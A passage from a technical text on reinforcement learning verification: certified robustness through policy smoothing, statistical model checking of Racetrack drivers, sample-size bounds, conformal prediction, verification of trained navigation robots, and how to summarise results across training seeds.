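Memory would remove the need for randomness. An agent that counts its steps can choose "right", "left", "right" and arrive in three steps. The agent has to remember its own actions or keep count, because its observations are all the same and a record of them alone would not be enough. Before switching off sampling in a policy that sees only part of the state, a team should check for loops of this kind.

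### When a deterministic policy is enough

In *Discrete Dynamic Programming* (1962), David Blackwell proved that a finite MDP with discounted rewards has an optimal policy that is memoryless and deterministic. The theorem assumes that the agent sees the full state and has no constraints to meet.

A linear program shows why, and also what changes when constraints are added. Let x(s,a) be the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The expected return is the sum of x(s,a) times the reward, so it is linear in x. Each state has one balance equation: visits to it equal its starting probability plus the discounted arrivals. A linear program with n equations has an optimal solution with at most n positive variables. Every visited state needs at least one, for the action taken there, so each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic.

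Each constraint on an expected cost adds an equation, which permits one more positive variable. With K constraints, an optimal policy therefore needs to randomize in at most K states. Eitan Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999) develops this theory. The example with A and B has one state and one constraint, and its optimal policy must randomize in that state.

The theorem also fails when part of the state is hidden. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, showed that the best memoryless stochastic policy can outperform the best memoryless deterministic one by an arbitrarily large margin. The linear program no longer applies, because an agent that cannot tell two states apart must use the same action probabilities in both.

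A policy may also need randomness against an opponent who adapts, even when the state is fully observable. *Markov Games as a Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Littman, 1994) illustrates this with rock, paper, scissors. An opponent who knows a player's deterministic policy can win every round, but a player who picks each move with probability 1/3 breaks even on average against any opponent. If the opponent's strategy is fixed and memoryless, the game is an ordinary MDP and a deterministic policy is enough.

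Blackwell's theorem guarantees that some deterministic policy is optimal, but not that a given network will perform well if it always takes its most probable action. In an unconstrained, fully observed MDP, a stochastic policy can be made deterministic by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest expected return, assuming that the agent follows the original policy afterwards. The resulting policy is never worse than the original. However, the chosen action may not be the network's most probable action, and finding it requires accurate estimates of each action's expected return.

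### Adding noise to withstand tampering

A team may make a deterministic policy random to defend it against attack. An attacker who can slightly alter an agent's camera image or sensor readings may be able to change its actions at critical moments. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) proposed a defence in which the agent adds normally distributed noise, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, to each observation before passing it to the network. This noise hides the attacker's small changes among larger random ones.

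The attacker has a budget B for the whole episode. If the changes to the observations have lengths e_1, e_2 and so on, then e_1² + e_2² + … must not exceed B². The attacker may save the budget for critical moments, such as when the ball nears the paddle in Pong, and may react to everything the agent has done so far.

Let p be the probability that a run without an attack succeeds, in whatever sense the team chooses, for example that it earns a certain score or has no collision. The central theorem guarantees that under any permitted attack, the probability of success is at least

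Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw falls below x, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For p = 0.99 and B = σ, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33, and the guarantee is Φ(1.33), or about 91%.

More noise weakens the attack but usually also lowers p. The table compares two imaginary agents, one with little noise that succeeds 99% of the time and one with twice as much noise that succeeds 90% of the time.

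| Attack budget B | Guaranteed success, σ = 1 | Guaranteed success, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 90% |
| 1 | 91% | 78% |
| 2 | 63% | 61% |
| 3 | 25% | 41% |

The noisier agent has the better guarantee only against the strongest of these attacks.

### Why one push is the worst case

The formula is easiest to derive for a single observation, where the attacker shifts the centre of the noise by a distance B. In the worst case, the noise values that lead to success form the set that loses the most probability under this shift, among all sets with probability p before it. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics, this set is everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Since the set has probability p before the shift, the boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from the original centre. The shift brings the centre closer to the boundary by B, which gives the formula.

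A run with many observations is harder, because the agent's actions reveal something about the noise it has already drawn. The attacker can use this to choose the next change, and the combined noise over the run is then no longer normally distributed. Kumar and colleagues deal with this in four steps:

1. An attacker who randomizes gains nothing. For any history, at least one of the possible changes is as damaging as the random choice among them.
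2. In the worst case, the attacker loses nothing by spending the whole budget.
3. Take the last two steps at which the attacker changes anything. Given the history up to that point, the noise in those steps is equally spread in all directions, so only the combined length of the two changes matters. A single change of that length at the earlier step is just as damaging in the worst case.
4. Repeating this merges all the changes into one push of length B on the first observation, to which the simple formula applies.

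This means that no attack on any agent can do more damage than a single early push does to the most vulnerable possible agent, though other attacks may work better on a real agent. Kumar and colleagues construct that most vulnerable agent, which plays a one-step game and succeeds only if its noisy observation falls below a threshold. Its success probability equals the bound, so the formula cannot be improved without further assumptions about the agent or the game.

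The proof holds even if the attacker knows all the past noise, as long as they cannot predict the current draw. An agent that reuses a known seed therefore has no guarantee. The agent also has to keep adding the noise after deployment.

### What the certificate covers

Applying the theorem requires an estimate of p. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per setting and used a lower limit for p with 95% confidence, so the guarantee is statistical. For games with many possible scores, they treated "scores more than x" as a kind of success for each x, used the formula to lower each probability, and added up the results to get a bound on the average score.

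Kumar and colleagues tested four tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and the Atari games Pong and Freeway. They ended each Pong game after one point, typically about 100 steps. In three of the tasks, the networks normally take their highest-scored action, so the added noise made these agents stochastic. The researchers also attacked ordinary agents without added noise, using the attack budget only when a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward. In Pong and the pole task, these agents did worse than the guaranteed minimum for the smoothed agents. The smoothed agents did much better under attack than their guarantees, but the researchers could not tell whether the bound was loose or their attack was weak.

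The certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong, partly because the budget needed to cover a given sensor error grows with the number of steps. A sensor that is off by 0.1σ at every step uses a budget of σ in 100 steps, and an agent with p = 0.99 has a guarantee of 91%. Over 1,000 steps, the same error uses 3.2σ, and the guarantee falls to 20% even if p stays at 0.99.

The certificate covers only tampering with observations. Its guarantee is also limited by the agent's ordinary performance, so an agent that already fails half the time gets a guaranteed success rate below 50%. Earlier proofs about the network may no longer apply. For example, a step-wise proof for all sensor readings in a box does not cover an agent that adds normally distributed noise to its readings, because the noise can push any reading outside the box.

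### Averaging the noise away again

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses noise differently. One of its methods feeds many noisy copies of an observation to the network, averages the score of each action, and takes the action with the highest average. With enough copies, the random errors cancel out and the agent is practically deterministic. If the scores lie between 0 and 1, and the best two averages are q_1 and q_2, then no change to the observation shorter than

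(σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(q_1) − Φ⁻¹(q_2))

can alter the chosen action. For averages of 0.8 and 0.6, this radius is about 0.29σ.

*CROP* can bound the reward of a whole run by following every action that an attack of a given size could cause at each step and taking the lowest total. If the radius is large enough at every step, there is only one run to follow. Otherwise the runs branch, much as they did for the sampled cruise control policies, and the search can become too large. *CROP* also has a method, closer to policy smoothing, that adds noise throughout the run and bounds the total reward directly.

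Later work builds on the direct approach. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) bounds the average total reward when the attacker alters either observations or actions, and it allows the attack's size to be measured in ways other than Euclidean length. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) changes training to maximize the policy's certified radius, so that the network already suits the noise it will receive in use.

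## Estimating failure rates of Racetrack drivers from simulated runs

The certificates for smoothed agents depend on a success rate that Kumar and colleagues estimated from simulated episodes. Statistical model checking uses this kind of estimate for verification. A program simulates many independent runs, checks each against the property, and estimates the failure rate, with a margin of error and a stated chance that the true rate falls outside it. The program doesn't need to list the states or look inside the network, so it can handle policies and models that are too large for Storm.

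Gros, Hermanns and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, applied the method to neural networks that drive a car around a track.

### The track and the driver

Racetrack began as a pen-and-paper game. The car occupies one cell of a grid and has a whole-number speed in each of two directions. At every step, the driver changes each speed by −1, 0 or 1, which gives nine possible actions, and the car moves accordingly. A run ends when the car reaches the goal line or hits a wall. Each action fails with probability 0.2, which imitates a slippery road, and the car then keeps its old speeds.

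The network has two hidden layers of 64 nodes. Its 15 inputs include the car's position, its velocity and the distance to the nearest wall in eight directions. Gros and colleagues used deep Q-learning to train it to estimate the expected return of each action. The trained policy takes the action with the highest estimate, so it is deterministic, and all the randomness comes from the road.

The reward was 100 for reaching the goal and between −20 and −50 for a crash. With heavier penalties, the networks learned to stand still or drive in circles, and with lighter ones they learned to crash quickly. The team chose these numbers because they made training work, so the return is a poor measure of how often the car crashes.

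The team measured this with modes, a statistical model checker that simulates the track and queries the network for an action at each step. They ran the analysis from every cell of the track, with the car starting at rest, and required an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence. Mazouni and colleagues point out that the approach treats the network as a black box but still needs an executable formal model of the task. On moderate-sized tracks, however, an ordinary model checker can use that model to compute the best result any driver could achieve.

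### What the maps revealed about training

Gros and colleagues coloured each cell by the result for a car starting there. On the smallest of three tracks, crash probabilities were mostly below 0.1, but higher in the left turn before the goal. On the other two tracks, crash probabilities exceeded 0.5 over large areas, even though Gros and colleagues had picked the networks with the highest returns.

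The team also mapped the probability of reaching the goal without a crash, which is a stricter test because a car can avoid crashing by never moving. They made the road more slippery than in training, with half of all actions failing, and compared the network with the best possible driver. Even the best driver could not always reach the goal, but the network matched that driver only near the goal line and did much worse elsewhere, so the slippery road explained only part of the network's failures.

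Two of the maps exposed problems that the training curves had hidden:

- On the larger of the two standard tracks, the average return rose slightly between 70,000 and 90,000 training episodes. But in one area near the start, the probability of reaching the goal fell below 0.25.
- On a ring-shaped track, a network that always started training from the starting line never learned to drive the top half. It had happened to find the goal by the bottom route first and then stopped exploring. Starting from random cells fixed this.

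The project page, *Deep Statistical Model Checking*, describes a follow-up that runs this analysis at regular intervals during training and concentrates further training on the weak areas. This significantly improved the resulting policies.

The maps cover only cars that start at rest. A car that enters the same cell at high speed may have a very different chance of crashing.

### How many runs are enough

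Suppose a policy fails with an unknown probability p, and it fails in a fraction p̂ of k independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the estimate is off by ε or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2kε²)

Setting the right-hand side to the permitted chance of error, δ, and solving for k gives

k ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 18,445 runs. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. About the same increase would instead raise the confidence from 95% to 99.9999%.

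Hoeffding's inequality requires more runs than necessary. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) recommends the Clopper-Pearson interval, which uses the exact binomial distribution and needs at most 9,701 runs for the same guarantee. The paper advises against the textbook interval based on the normal distribution because, for some values of p, that interval excludes p more often than its stated confidence level allows.

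The number of states does not appear in either calculation. When the Racetrack team later divided each cell of a track into up to 25 smaller ones, the model grew to almost 150 million states, but the number of runs per starting cell hardly changed. It varied more between trained networks, because a success rate near one half takes the most runs to estimate. Computing time per cell grew roughly in proportion to the track's length, because the runs became longer. There were also more cells to cover, and the whole study took 158,377 processing hours.

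The 95% confidence applies to each cell separately. The larger standard track has a grid of 30 × 33 cells, so as many as 50 of its 990 estimates could be expected to be off by more than 0.01. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, the team could divide the 5% chance of error by 990. This takes 52,933 runs per cell by Hoeffding's inequality, a little under three times as many.

Spreading the random draws more evenly can reduce the number of runs needed. *STMC* (Roohi, Wang and colleagues, 2020) divides the range of possible draws into equal parts, samples from each, and pairs draws with their mirror images. With many parts, this cut the number of runs by more than a factor of three on average.

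### When no run fails

For a good policy, the usual result is no failures at all. If the true failure probability is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a driver completes n independent simulated runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 is −ln 0.05, or 2.996, rounded. After 300 runs without a failure, the bound is about 1%. After only the 20 test episodes suggested in the Stable-Baselines3 documentation, the exact bound would be 14%, even with no failures.

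Showing that a failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure. If one of those runs fails, the bound rises to about 1.6 in a million. Proving the one-in-a-million bound with Hoeffding's inequality would take more than a trillion runs, because the inequality does not account for how little the outcomes vary when failures are rare.

The rule assumes that the team tests one policy once. Suppose a team keeps retraining and testing until a policy passes, and each candidate has a failure rate of exactly one in a million. Each has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of 20 candidates passes is 64%.

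### Stopping early

A driver that crashes in all of its first 50 runs does not need another 18,000. But it is not valid to recompute an ordinary confidence interval after every run and stop as soon as it is narrow enough. The interval's width depends on the results so far, so a lucky streak can end the test too soon. For example, after a single run without a crash, the estimated failure rate is 0 and the textbook interval has zero width.

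Budde and colleagues found that only two of the ten tools they surveyed had a provably sound default method for choosing the number of runs during simulation. Earlier versions of modes used a method that seems reliable in practice but lacks a complete proof. The Racetrack results probably depend on this method, since the number of runs varied from cell to cell.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, does allow early stopping. It answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether the crash probability is below 10%. The tester first chooses an indifference region, say 9% to 11%, in which either answer is acceptable. The test then compares how well the two ends of the region explain the results. It starts with a ratio of 1 and updates it after every run:

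- After a crash, it multiplies the ratio by 0.11/0.09, or about 1.22.
- After a clean run, it multiplies the ratio by 0.89/0.91, or about 0.98.

The test classifies the rate as too high if the ratio reaches 20 and as low enough if it falls to 1/20. The error guarantee follows from the argument used for certificates. If the true rate is 9% or less, the ratio does not increase on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. If the true rate is 11% or more, the same argument applied to the inverse of the ratio shows that the chance of the ratio ever falling to 1/20 is also at most 5%.

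A driver that never crashes passes after 135 runs, and one that crashes half the time fails after about 35 on average. A driver with a crash rate of exactly 10% takes about 2,000 runs. The test saves runs because it only decides whether a driver passes or fails, without estimating its crash rate.

*Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) uses a Bayesian test instead. The test starts with a prior that makes every success probability between 0 and 1 equally likely. After s successes and v failures, the posterior is a Beta(s + 1, v + 1) distribution, and the test stops when enough of this distribution lies on one side of the required success probability.

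Belzner and Wirsing intend this to limit the rates of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, but the limit holds only on average over policies drawn from the starting belief. Suppose the requirement is a 90% success rate with 95% confidence. The starting belief already assigns 90% probability to success rates below 90%, so the test rejects a policy after a single failure in the first two runs. A policy that succeeds 91% of the time meets the requirement, yet the test has a 17% chance of rejecting it within two runs.

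### What changes when the policy is random

Estimating the failure rate of a policy that samples its actions takes no more runs than estimating that of a deterministic policy on a slippery road. The formulas only require the runs to be independent, whether the randomness comes from the road or the policy.

Far fewer runs are needed when both the policy and the track are deterministic. If Racetrack actions never failed, one run of a deterministic policy from each cell would be enough, so at most 990 runs would replace up to 18 million. A policy that sampled its actions would again require many runs per cell, even on that track.

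Sampling also makes failures harder to reproduce. With a deterministic driver, a record of which actions slipped is enough to replay a crash. With a sampled policy, the tester also needs to know which actions the policy drew, so the program must save either the seed or the actions. But reusing one seed for every test is a mistake, because all runs from the same start would then be identical.

### Making rare failures more common

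Importance sampling makes failures more frequent in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose a car crashes only if its first five actions all slip. If each action normally slips with probability 0.2, the probability of a crash is 0.2^5, or 0.00032. If the tester raises the slip probability to 0.8, about a third of the runs crash. Each crash then counts as (0.2/0.8)^5, or 1/1,024, of a crash, so the estimate still averages 0.00032.

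Estimating this probability with a typical error of 10% takes about 312,000 ordinary runs but about 205 of these altered ones. If a policy samples its actions, the tester can also make unlikely actions more frequent and correct for the change in the same way.

The estimate is right on average, but any single estimate can be badly wrong if the tester makes the wrong events more frequent. Suppose the car also crashes whenever none of its first five actions slips. Such a crash happens in a third of ordinary runs, but it is so rare on the altered road that 205 runs there have only a 6% chance of including one. The tester would most likely report a failure rate near 0.0003 for a car that crashes a third of the time. Adding some ordinary runs would reveal this mistake, but not a second kind of failure that is rare on both roads.

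Dangerous situations are harder to identify when failures are too rare to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), by Jonathan Uesato and colleagues, proposed learning from versions of the agent saved earlier in training, which fail more often. A second network learns to predict failures from those runs, then picks the starting conditions for testing the finished agent. In simulated driving and humanoid control, this found failures far faster than random testing, and importance weights kept the estimated failure rates correct on average. The approach depends on the finished agent failing in situations similar to those where its earlier versions failed.

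Other searches look only for failures and do not estimate how often they occur. Mazouni and colleagues describe genetic algorithms that combine and alter a population of test cases, keeping the most promising ones for the next round. A failure found this way is real, at least in the simulator. If the search finds no failures, the rule of three does not apply, because the test cases are not a random sample from the conditions of use.

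### A safety margin for the next run

Counting crashes ignores how close the other runs came to crashing. Conformal prediction uses this information. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use for autonomous systems.

The tester gives each of K runs a score, where higher is worse, and sorts the scores. The score of the next run will be at most the p-th smallest of them with probability at least 1 − δ, where

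p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. For example, suppose a robot completes 999 runs and the score is based on its smallest distance from any obstacle. For δ = 0.01, the tester takes the tenth-smallest distance, say 40 cm. The next run will then stay at least 40 cm from every obstacle with a probability of at least 99%.

The new run and the 999 old ones come from the same source, so by symmetry the new run is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It comes closer than 40 cm only if it is one of the ten closest, which has a probability of at most 10/1,000. This proof holds for any policy, deterministic or stochastic.

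The 99% is an average over possible test sets as well as over the next run, so it may not hold for the particular test set the tester has. With only 99 runs, the tester can claim 99% for the smallest distance observed, but in up to 37% of such test sets, the true probability that a run comes closer is above 1%. To be 95% confident that this probability is at most 1%, the tester needs 299 runs, which agrees with the rule of three.

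Conformal prediction also requires the next run to come from the same conditions as the test runs. If the floor becomes slippery or the team retrains the policy, the 40 cm figure is no longer guaranteed. Hoeffding's inequality and the rule of three depend on the same assumption.

### Verified drones in a different simulator

Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, trained deterministic policies to balance a pole on a cart and to fly a four-rotor drone. Each test scenario combines a random start state from a chosen region with a random sequence of disturbances. If the policy breaks a safety limit or falls short of a minimum reward in any scenario, the method adds that scenario to the training set and tries again. If the policy passes every scenario, the method enlarges the region and repeats the process.

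The final policies passed with no violations, which shows with 99% confidence that at most 1% of scenarios lead to a violation. For a single test, 459 scenarios without a violation are enough to show this, the same number that RF-ProVe uses to test a box. However, 1% is not a small risk for a drone that flies often, as the earlier example of a repeated 1% slip showed.

The method also tests many policies before it finishes, so the 99% confidence does not hold for the whole procedure. With 20 tests, the chance of accepting at least one bad policy could be as high as 18%. Dividing the permitted 1% chance of error equally among the 20 tests would fix this and would require only 757 failure-free scenarios per test.

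The verified region was 6.14 times as large as that of a mathematically certified linear controller on the pole task, and 224 times as large on the drone task. The pole task has four state variables and the drone has twelve, so if both figures compare volumes, the gain per dimension is about the same, with each region about 57% wider on average.

For comparison, Curcio and colleagues trained four other policies per task with variants of a standard algorithm, SAC. These policies levelled off at similar returns in training, but in the original regions they broke safety limits in 2.6% to 13.7% of pole scenarios and 5% to 48% of drone scenarios. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since only the new method trained on the failures the verifier found. The new method also used up to 1,000 processor cores, while each SAC policy trained on one.

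On real hardware, with a powerful fan blowing at the drone, the final policies completed their flights and the linear controller failed. The policies from the first stage of training had passed the same statistical test over the smaller region, but they often did not transfer. One of the two could not stabilise the pole, and neither could complete the drone's course in a more realistic simulator. Curcio and colleagues conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a policy is ready for use. Their evidence comes from two systems, and the size of the region does not give a failure rate for the real robot.

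## Verifying and summarising many trained navigation robots

Most verification results so far cover one or a few trained networks. But training is random. The seed determines the network's initial weights and the actions it tries during training, so running the same code with two seeds produces two different policies. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) trained 780 policies for one robot and checked each one.

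The robot, a Turtlebot 3, has to reach a target without a map. Seven laser sensors, 30° apart, measure the distance to the nearest obstacle, and two more inputs give the target's direction and distance. At each step the robot moves 5 cm forward or turns 30° left or right on the spot. The researchers trained policies with DDQN, which estimates the value of each action, and with Reinforce and PPO, which learn action probabilities. Each algorithm produced 260 policies, with five saved versions from each of 52 seeds. The researchers kept only policies that succeeded in at least 96% of training runs.

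### Two policies out of 780

Three of the six properties concern collisions. The robot must not move forward if an obstacle is within 18.5 cm, either straight ahead or 30° to the left or right, and the other directions are clear. The other three concern endless loops, in which the robot alternates between left and right turns or keeps turning in a full circle. For these, Amir and colleagues chained 2 or 12 copies of the network, as whiRL did for Aurora. A turn shifts the laser readings by exactly one sensor, which makes consecutive inputs easy to link.

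| Policies that passed, out of 260 | DDQN | Reinforce | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three collision properties | 0 | 4 | 24 |
| No alternating loop | 0 | 115 | 45 |
| No full circle to the left | 77 | 185 | 198 |
| No full circle to the right | 61 | 97 | 198 |
| All six properties | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The counts for full circles are minimums, because many of those queries reached the 12-hour limit. For DDQN, more than half did.

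A success rate of 96% or more was therefore almost no guide to whether a policy would pass. A policy can succeed that often and still fail verification, because one bad sensor reading is enough to refute a property and the robot may rarely meet it. Amir and colleagues reproduced collision and loop violations on a physical robot. The violations were also hard to find by other means, as a search that follows the network's gradients towards bad inputs found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations.

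Further training sometimes undid a good result. Amir and colleagues counted the cases where a policy avoided full circles at one point in training but a later version from the same seed did not. They found 21 cases with DDQN, 10 with Reinforce and one with PPO. A verdict on one saved network therefore may not hold for others trained from the same seed.

### What a pass was worth

Reinforce and PPO train stochastic policies, but Amir and colleagues checked versions that always take the most likely action. They acknowledge that for a stochastic policy, their method can show only that a violation is possible, not how likely it is.

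They also counted a collision as a violation only if the score for "forward" beat the scores for both turns by a margin of 0.042 for DDQN, 1.904 for Reinforce and 4.821 for PPO. The margins differ to allow a fair comparison between algorithms whose outputs have different scales. Each margin is larger than 75% of the gaps between the best and second-best scores in a sample of ordinary decisions.

The margin makes a failure more serious. If PPO's scores are logits, as their size suggests, a lead of 4.821 over both turns gives "forward" a probability of at least 98%, so a robot that samples its actions would almost certainly drive into the obstacle too. For Reinforce, the probability of "forward" is at least 77%.

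The margin also makes a pass much weaker evidence of safety. A PPO policy can pass even if "forward" leads both turns by 4.8 with an obstacle right in front, and the most-likely-action version would then collide. The collision checks therefore don't prove that the 24 PPO policies that passed are free of such collisions. Without the margin, the number of passes would have been the same or lower.

Only a deterministic robot can be trapped in a loop forever. A robot that samples its actions will eventually break out, as the agent in Sutton and Barto's corridor does, though it may take a long time.

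### Measuring how much of the input space is unsafe

When 752 of 780 policies fail at least one collision property, a yes-or-no verdict is not much help in ranking them. Corsi, Marchesini and Farinelli (2021), in *Formal Verification of Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Tasks in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed the violation rate instead:

violation rate = volume of inputs where the policy acts unsafely / volume of the property's input region

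Their tool, ProVe, computes it by splitting the region into boxes and bounding the network's scores on each box, as in the branch-and-bound method used for ACAS Xu. ProVe stops splitting at a chosen precision, such as the precision of the robot's laser.

Corsi and colleagues compared six aircraft collision avoidance networks that all achieved the maximum reward. The two properties required the aircraft never to turn left when an intruder was close on the left, and never to turn right when one was close on the right.

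| Violation rate | Collisions |
|---|---|
| about 50% | 14.21% |
| about 40% | 9.34% |
| about 30% | 8.22% |
| about 20% | 5.04% |
| about 10% | 3.71% |
| about 5% | 0.72% |

The reward could not distinguish these networks, but the violation rate ranked them correctly. However, the collision figures are estimates, made by comparing each network's choices with the correct actions in a set of dangerous situations, not by simulating flights.

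Corsi and colleagues call the violation rate an upper bound on the real probability of failure. This holds in their table but not in general, because the rate measures how much of the input region is unsafe, regardless of how often the robot encounters those inputs. If unsafe inputs fill 1% of the region but the robot spends 30% of its time among them, it acts unsafely 30% of the time despite a violation rate of 1%.

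The rate is also useful for tracking a policy's safety during training. Early on, the policies had few violations because they hardly moved. Safety then rose with the success rate to its best values, became unstable, and dropped overall late in training while success stayed high. Corsi and colleagues attribute this drop to the agents learning shorter and riskier paths.

### Switching on a shield only where it is needed

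A map of unsafe inputs can also help protect the robot while it runs. Corsi and colleagues suggest checking each observation against the list of unsafe boxes before the robot acts. At the violation rates they measured, this was fast enough for a robot arm whose movements take about 0.01 seconds, but at a violation rate of about 12%, searching the list would have taken about a second.

*Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) develops this idea for shields, which replace unsafe actions, as in the sepsis case. Running a shield at every step is slow, so before deployment the method divides the input space into regions where the policy is safe and regions where it may not be, and compresses the description of the second group. During operation, the shield runs only when an observation falls in a possibly unsafe region.

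Labelling an unsafe region safe in such a map is much worse than labelling a safe region unsafe, which only wastes some computing time. It removes the protection where the robot needs it. The method therefore first uses sampling to find regions that look safe and then has a formal verifier confirm them.

For a mapless navigation robot, the properties concern single steps. One requires the robot's next move to be no longer than the free space in front of it. *Verification-Guided Shielding* states that meeting such constraints does not guarantee absolute safety.

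The saving requires a deterministic policy, because with a sampled softmax policy the shield would have to be active in every state that has an unsafe action.

### The policy behind the learning curve

Few teams verify every policy they train. Most summarise training with a learning curve, which plots reward against training time. Each point is usually an average over recent episodes. Gross and Spieker, for example, average over 100 episodes in their three small games. Keshari (2026) points out in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* that such an average does not describe any single version of the network.

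A PPO training curve also measures the policy while it samples its actions, whereas final tests often use the version that always takes the most likely action. Stable-Baselines3's *Evaluation Helper* documents a test function that turns sampling off by default, and the library's guide warns that the training curve "underestimates the agent's true performance".

That is not always so. Keshari tested PPO networks both ways on game levels they had not trained on, with six training runs per game, and compared them with an agent that acts at random:

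| Game | Sampled | Most likely action | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.17 |
| Coinrun | 5.72 | 3.57 | 3.28 |
| Heist | 2.88 | 0.45 | 3.15 |
| Fruitbot | 22.89 | 25.79 | −2.66 |

In Miner, the same weights score five times as much as a random agent when run stochastically, but about half as much when run deterministically. Keshari suspects that the deterministic version repeats the same failing moves where a random agent would eventually reach the goal by chance, but did not isolate the cause. Another possible explanation is that several buttons have the same effect, which splits the probability of a good move among them. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent buttons before choosing did not raise the score above the random agent's in Miner or Heist, so this cannot fully explain the low scores.

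*Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026) also found that the effect depends on the task. Switching off sampling greatly reduced the reward for a simulated leg, but mostly preserved or raised it for a simulated dog learning to stand.

Published tests may also leave sampling on. Keshari examined the code of twelve earlier projects on these games. Eleven tested on new levels, and all of those sampled the actions of their PPO-style agents. Nine of the eleven did not explicitly set whether to sample in their evaluation code.

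The same mismatch probably affects the 780 robots. For Reinforce and PPO, the success rates of at least 96% would have been measured on the sampling versions, while the verdicts apply to the deterministic ones.

### Ten seeds, one of them unsafe

Suppose a team trains a navigation robot with ten seeds and tests the ten finished policies with sampling switched off. A run scores up to 100 points for reaching the target quickly and 0 for a collision. The average scores are

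95, 93, 94, 96, 92, 95, 93, 94, 94 and 94.

The first nine policies never collide. The tenth cuts corners, so it scores 99 when it arrives, but it collides in 5% of runs. Its average score is 0.95 × 99, or about 94, which equals the average of all ten policies.

The usual summaries all look fine:

- The **mean** and the **median** are both 94.
- The **interquartile mean**, which drops the best and worst quarter of the scores (here two at each end) and averages the rest, is also 94.
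- A **performance profile** plots the share of runs that score above each possible value. It shows that all ten score above 90.
- A **bootstrap interval** estimates the uncertainty. A program draws ten scores at random from the ten, with replacement, takes their mean, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these means lie between about 93.3 and 94.7.

These are all correct summaries of the reward, but the reward doesn't show the collisions. Averaging the collision rates would not help much either. The mean is 0.5%, which meets a limit of 1%, even though the tenth policy's rate is five times that limit.

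Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) use a similar average in *CRAX*, their work on safe reinforcement learning. They count a policy as safe if its total cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, is below 25. They chose ten seeds because their confidence intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. This is a sensible way to estimate a mean, but ten seeds may not include a rare bad one.

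Now suppose the tenth policy fails completely and scores 0. The mean falls to 84.6, but the median is still 94 and the interquartile mean is 93.8. The performance profile does show the failure, since only 90% of runs now score above 90.

### Where these summaries came from, and the advice since

*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) popularised the interquartile mean, performance profiles and bootstrap intervals in this field. At the time, researchers typically trained each algorithm 3 to 10 times per task and reported a single number. Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that the usual summary, the median over games, needed about 50 to 100 runs to stabilise, while the interquartile mean needed far fewer.

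They wanted to compare algorithms across many tasks. Ten runs on 26 games give 260 scores, and their bootstrap resamples the runs of each game separately before combining them. Dropping the highest and lowest scores mostly removes games that are trivial or nearly impossible, but on a single task it removes the policies that went wrong.

Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) raise this objection in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. They saw rare, catastrophic failures of the algorithm DQN in nearly every environment they tried, including agents that learned to jump off a cliff immediately, every time. In one environment, about 5% of training runs ended badly. At that rate, ten runs have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of including no such failures, and the bootstrap interval is then misleadingly narrow. They still recommend the bootstrap by default, provided there are enough runs.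 *Position* (2024) also warns that bootstrap intervals may not reach their stated confidence when there are few seeds.

The interquartile mean is still used for single tasks. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) trains with nine seeds and discards the two best and two worst, because the results often have extreme values or fall into two clusters. This gives a stable picture of a typical run but excludes the two worst seeds, which are the ones to examine for safety.

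Patterson and colleagues also distinguish confidence intervals from tolerance intervals. A confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards zero width as runs are added, but a tolerance interval stays wide if the policies differ, because it is meant to contain a given share of all the policies the recipe could produce. Tolerance intervals take more runs than most studies have. A team needs 46 runs to be 95% confident that the range from its lowest to its highest score covers at least 90% of future policies. With ten runs, the confidence is only 26%.

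### How often does the recipe give a safe policy?

To determine whether the tenth robot is safe, the team has to prove the property for that robot's frozen network or estimate its failure rate from enough rollouts, as with the Racetrack drivers. The scores of the other nine robots are irrelevant to whether the tenth is safe.

A team that plans to retrain needs to know how often the training recipe works. In that estimate, each training run counts as one data point, however many rollouts the team makes with the trained policy. *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), a study of language models, applies this rule explicitly and never treats sampled responses as separate training runs.

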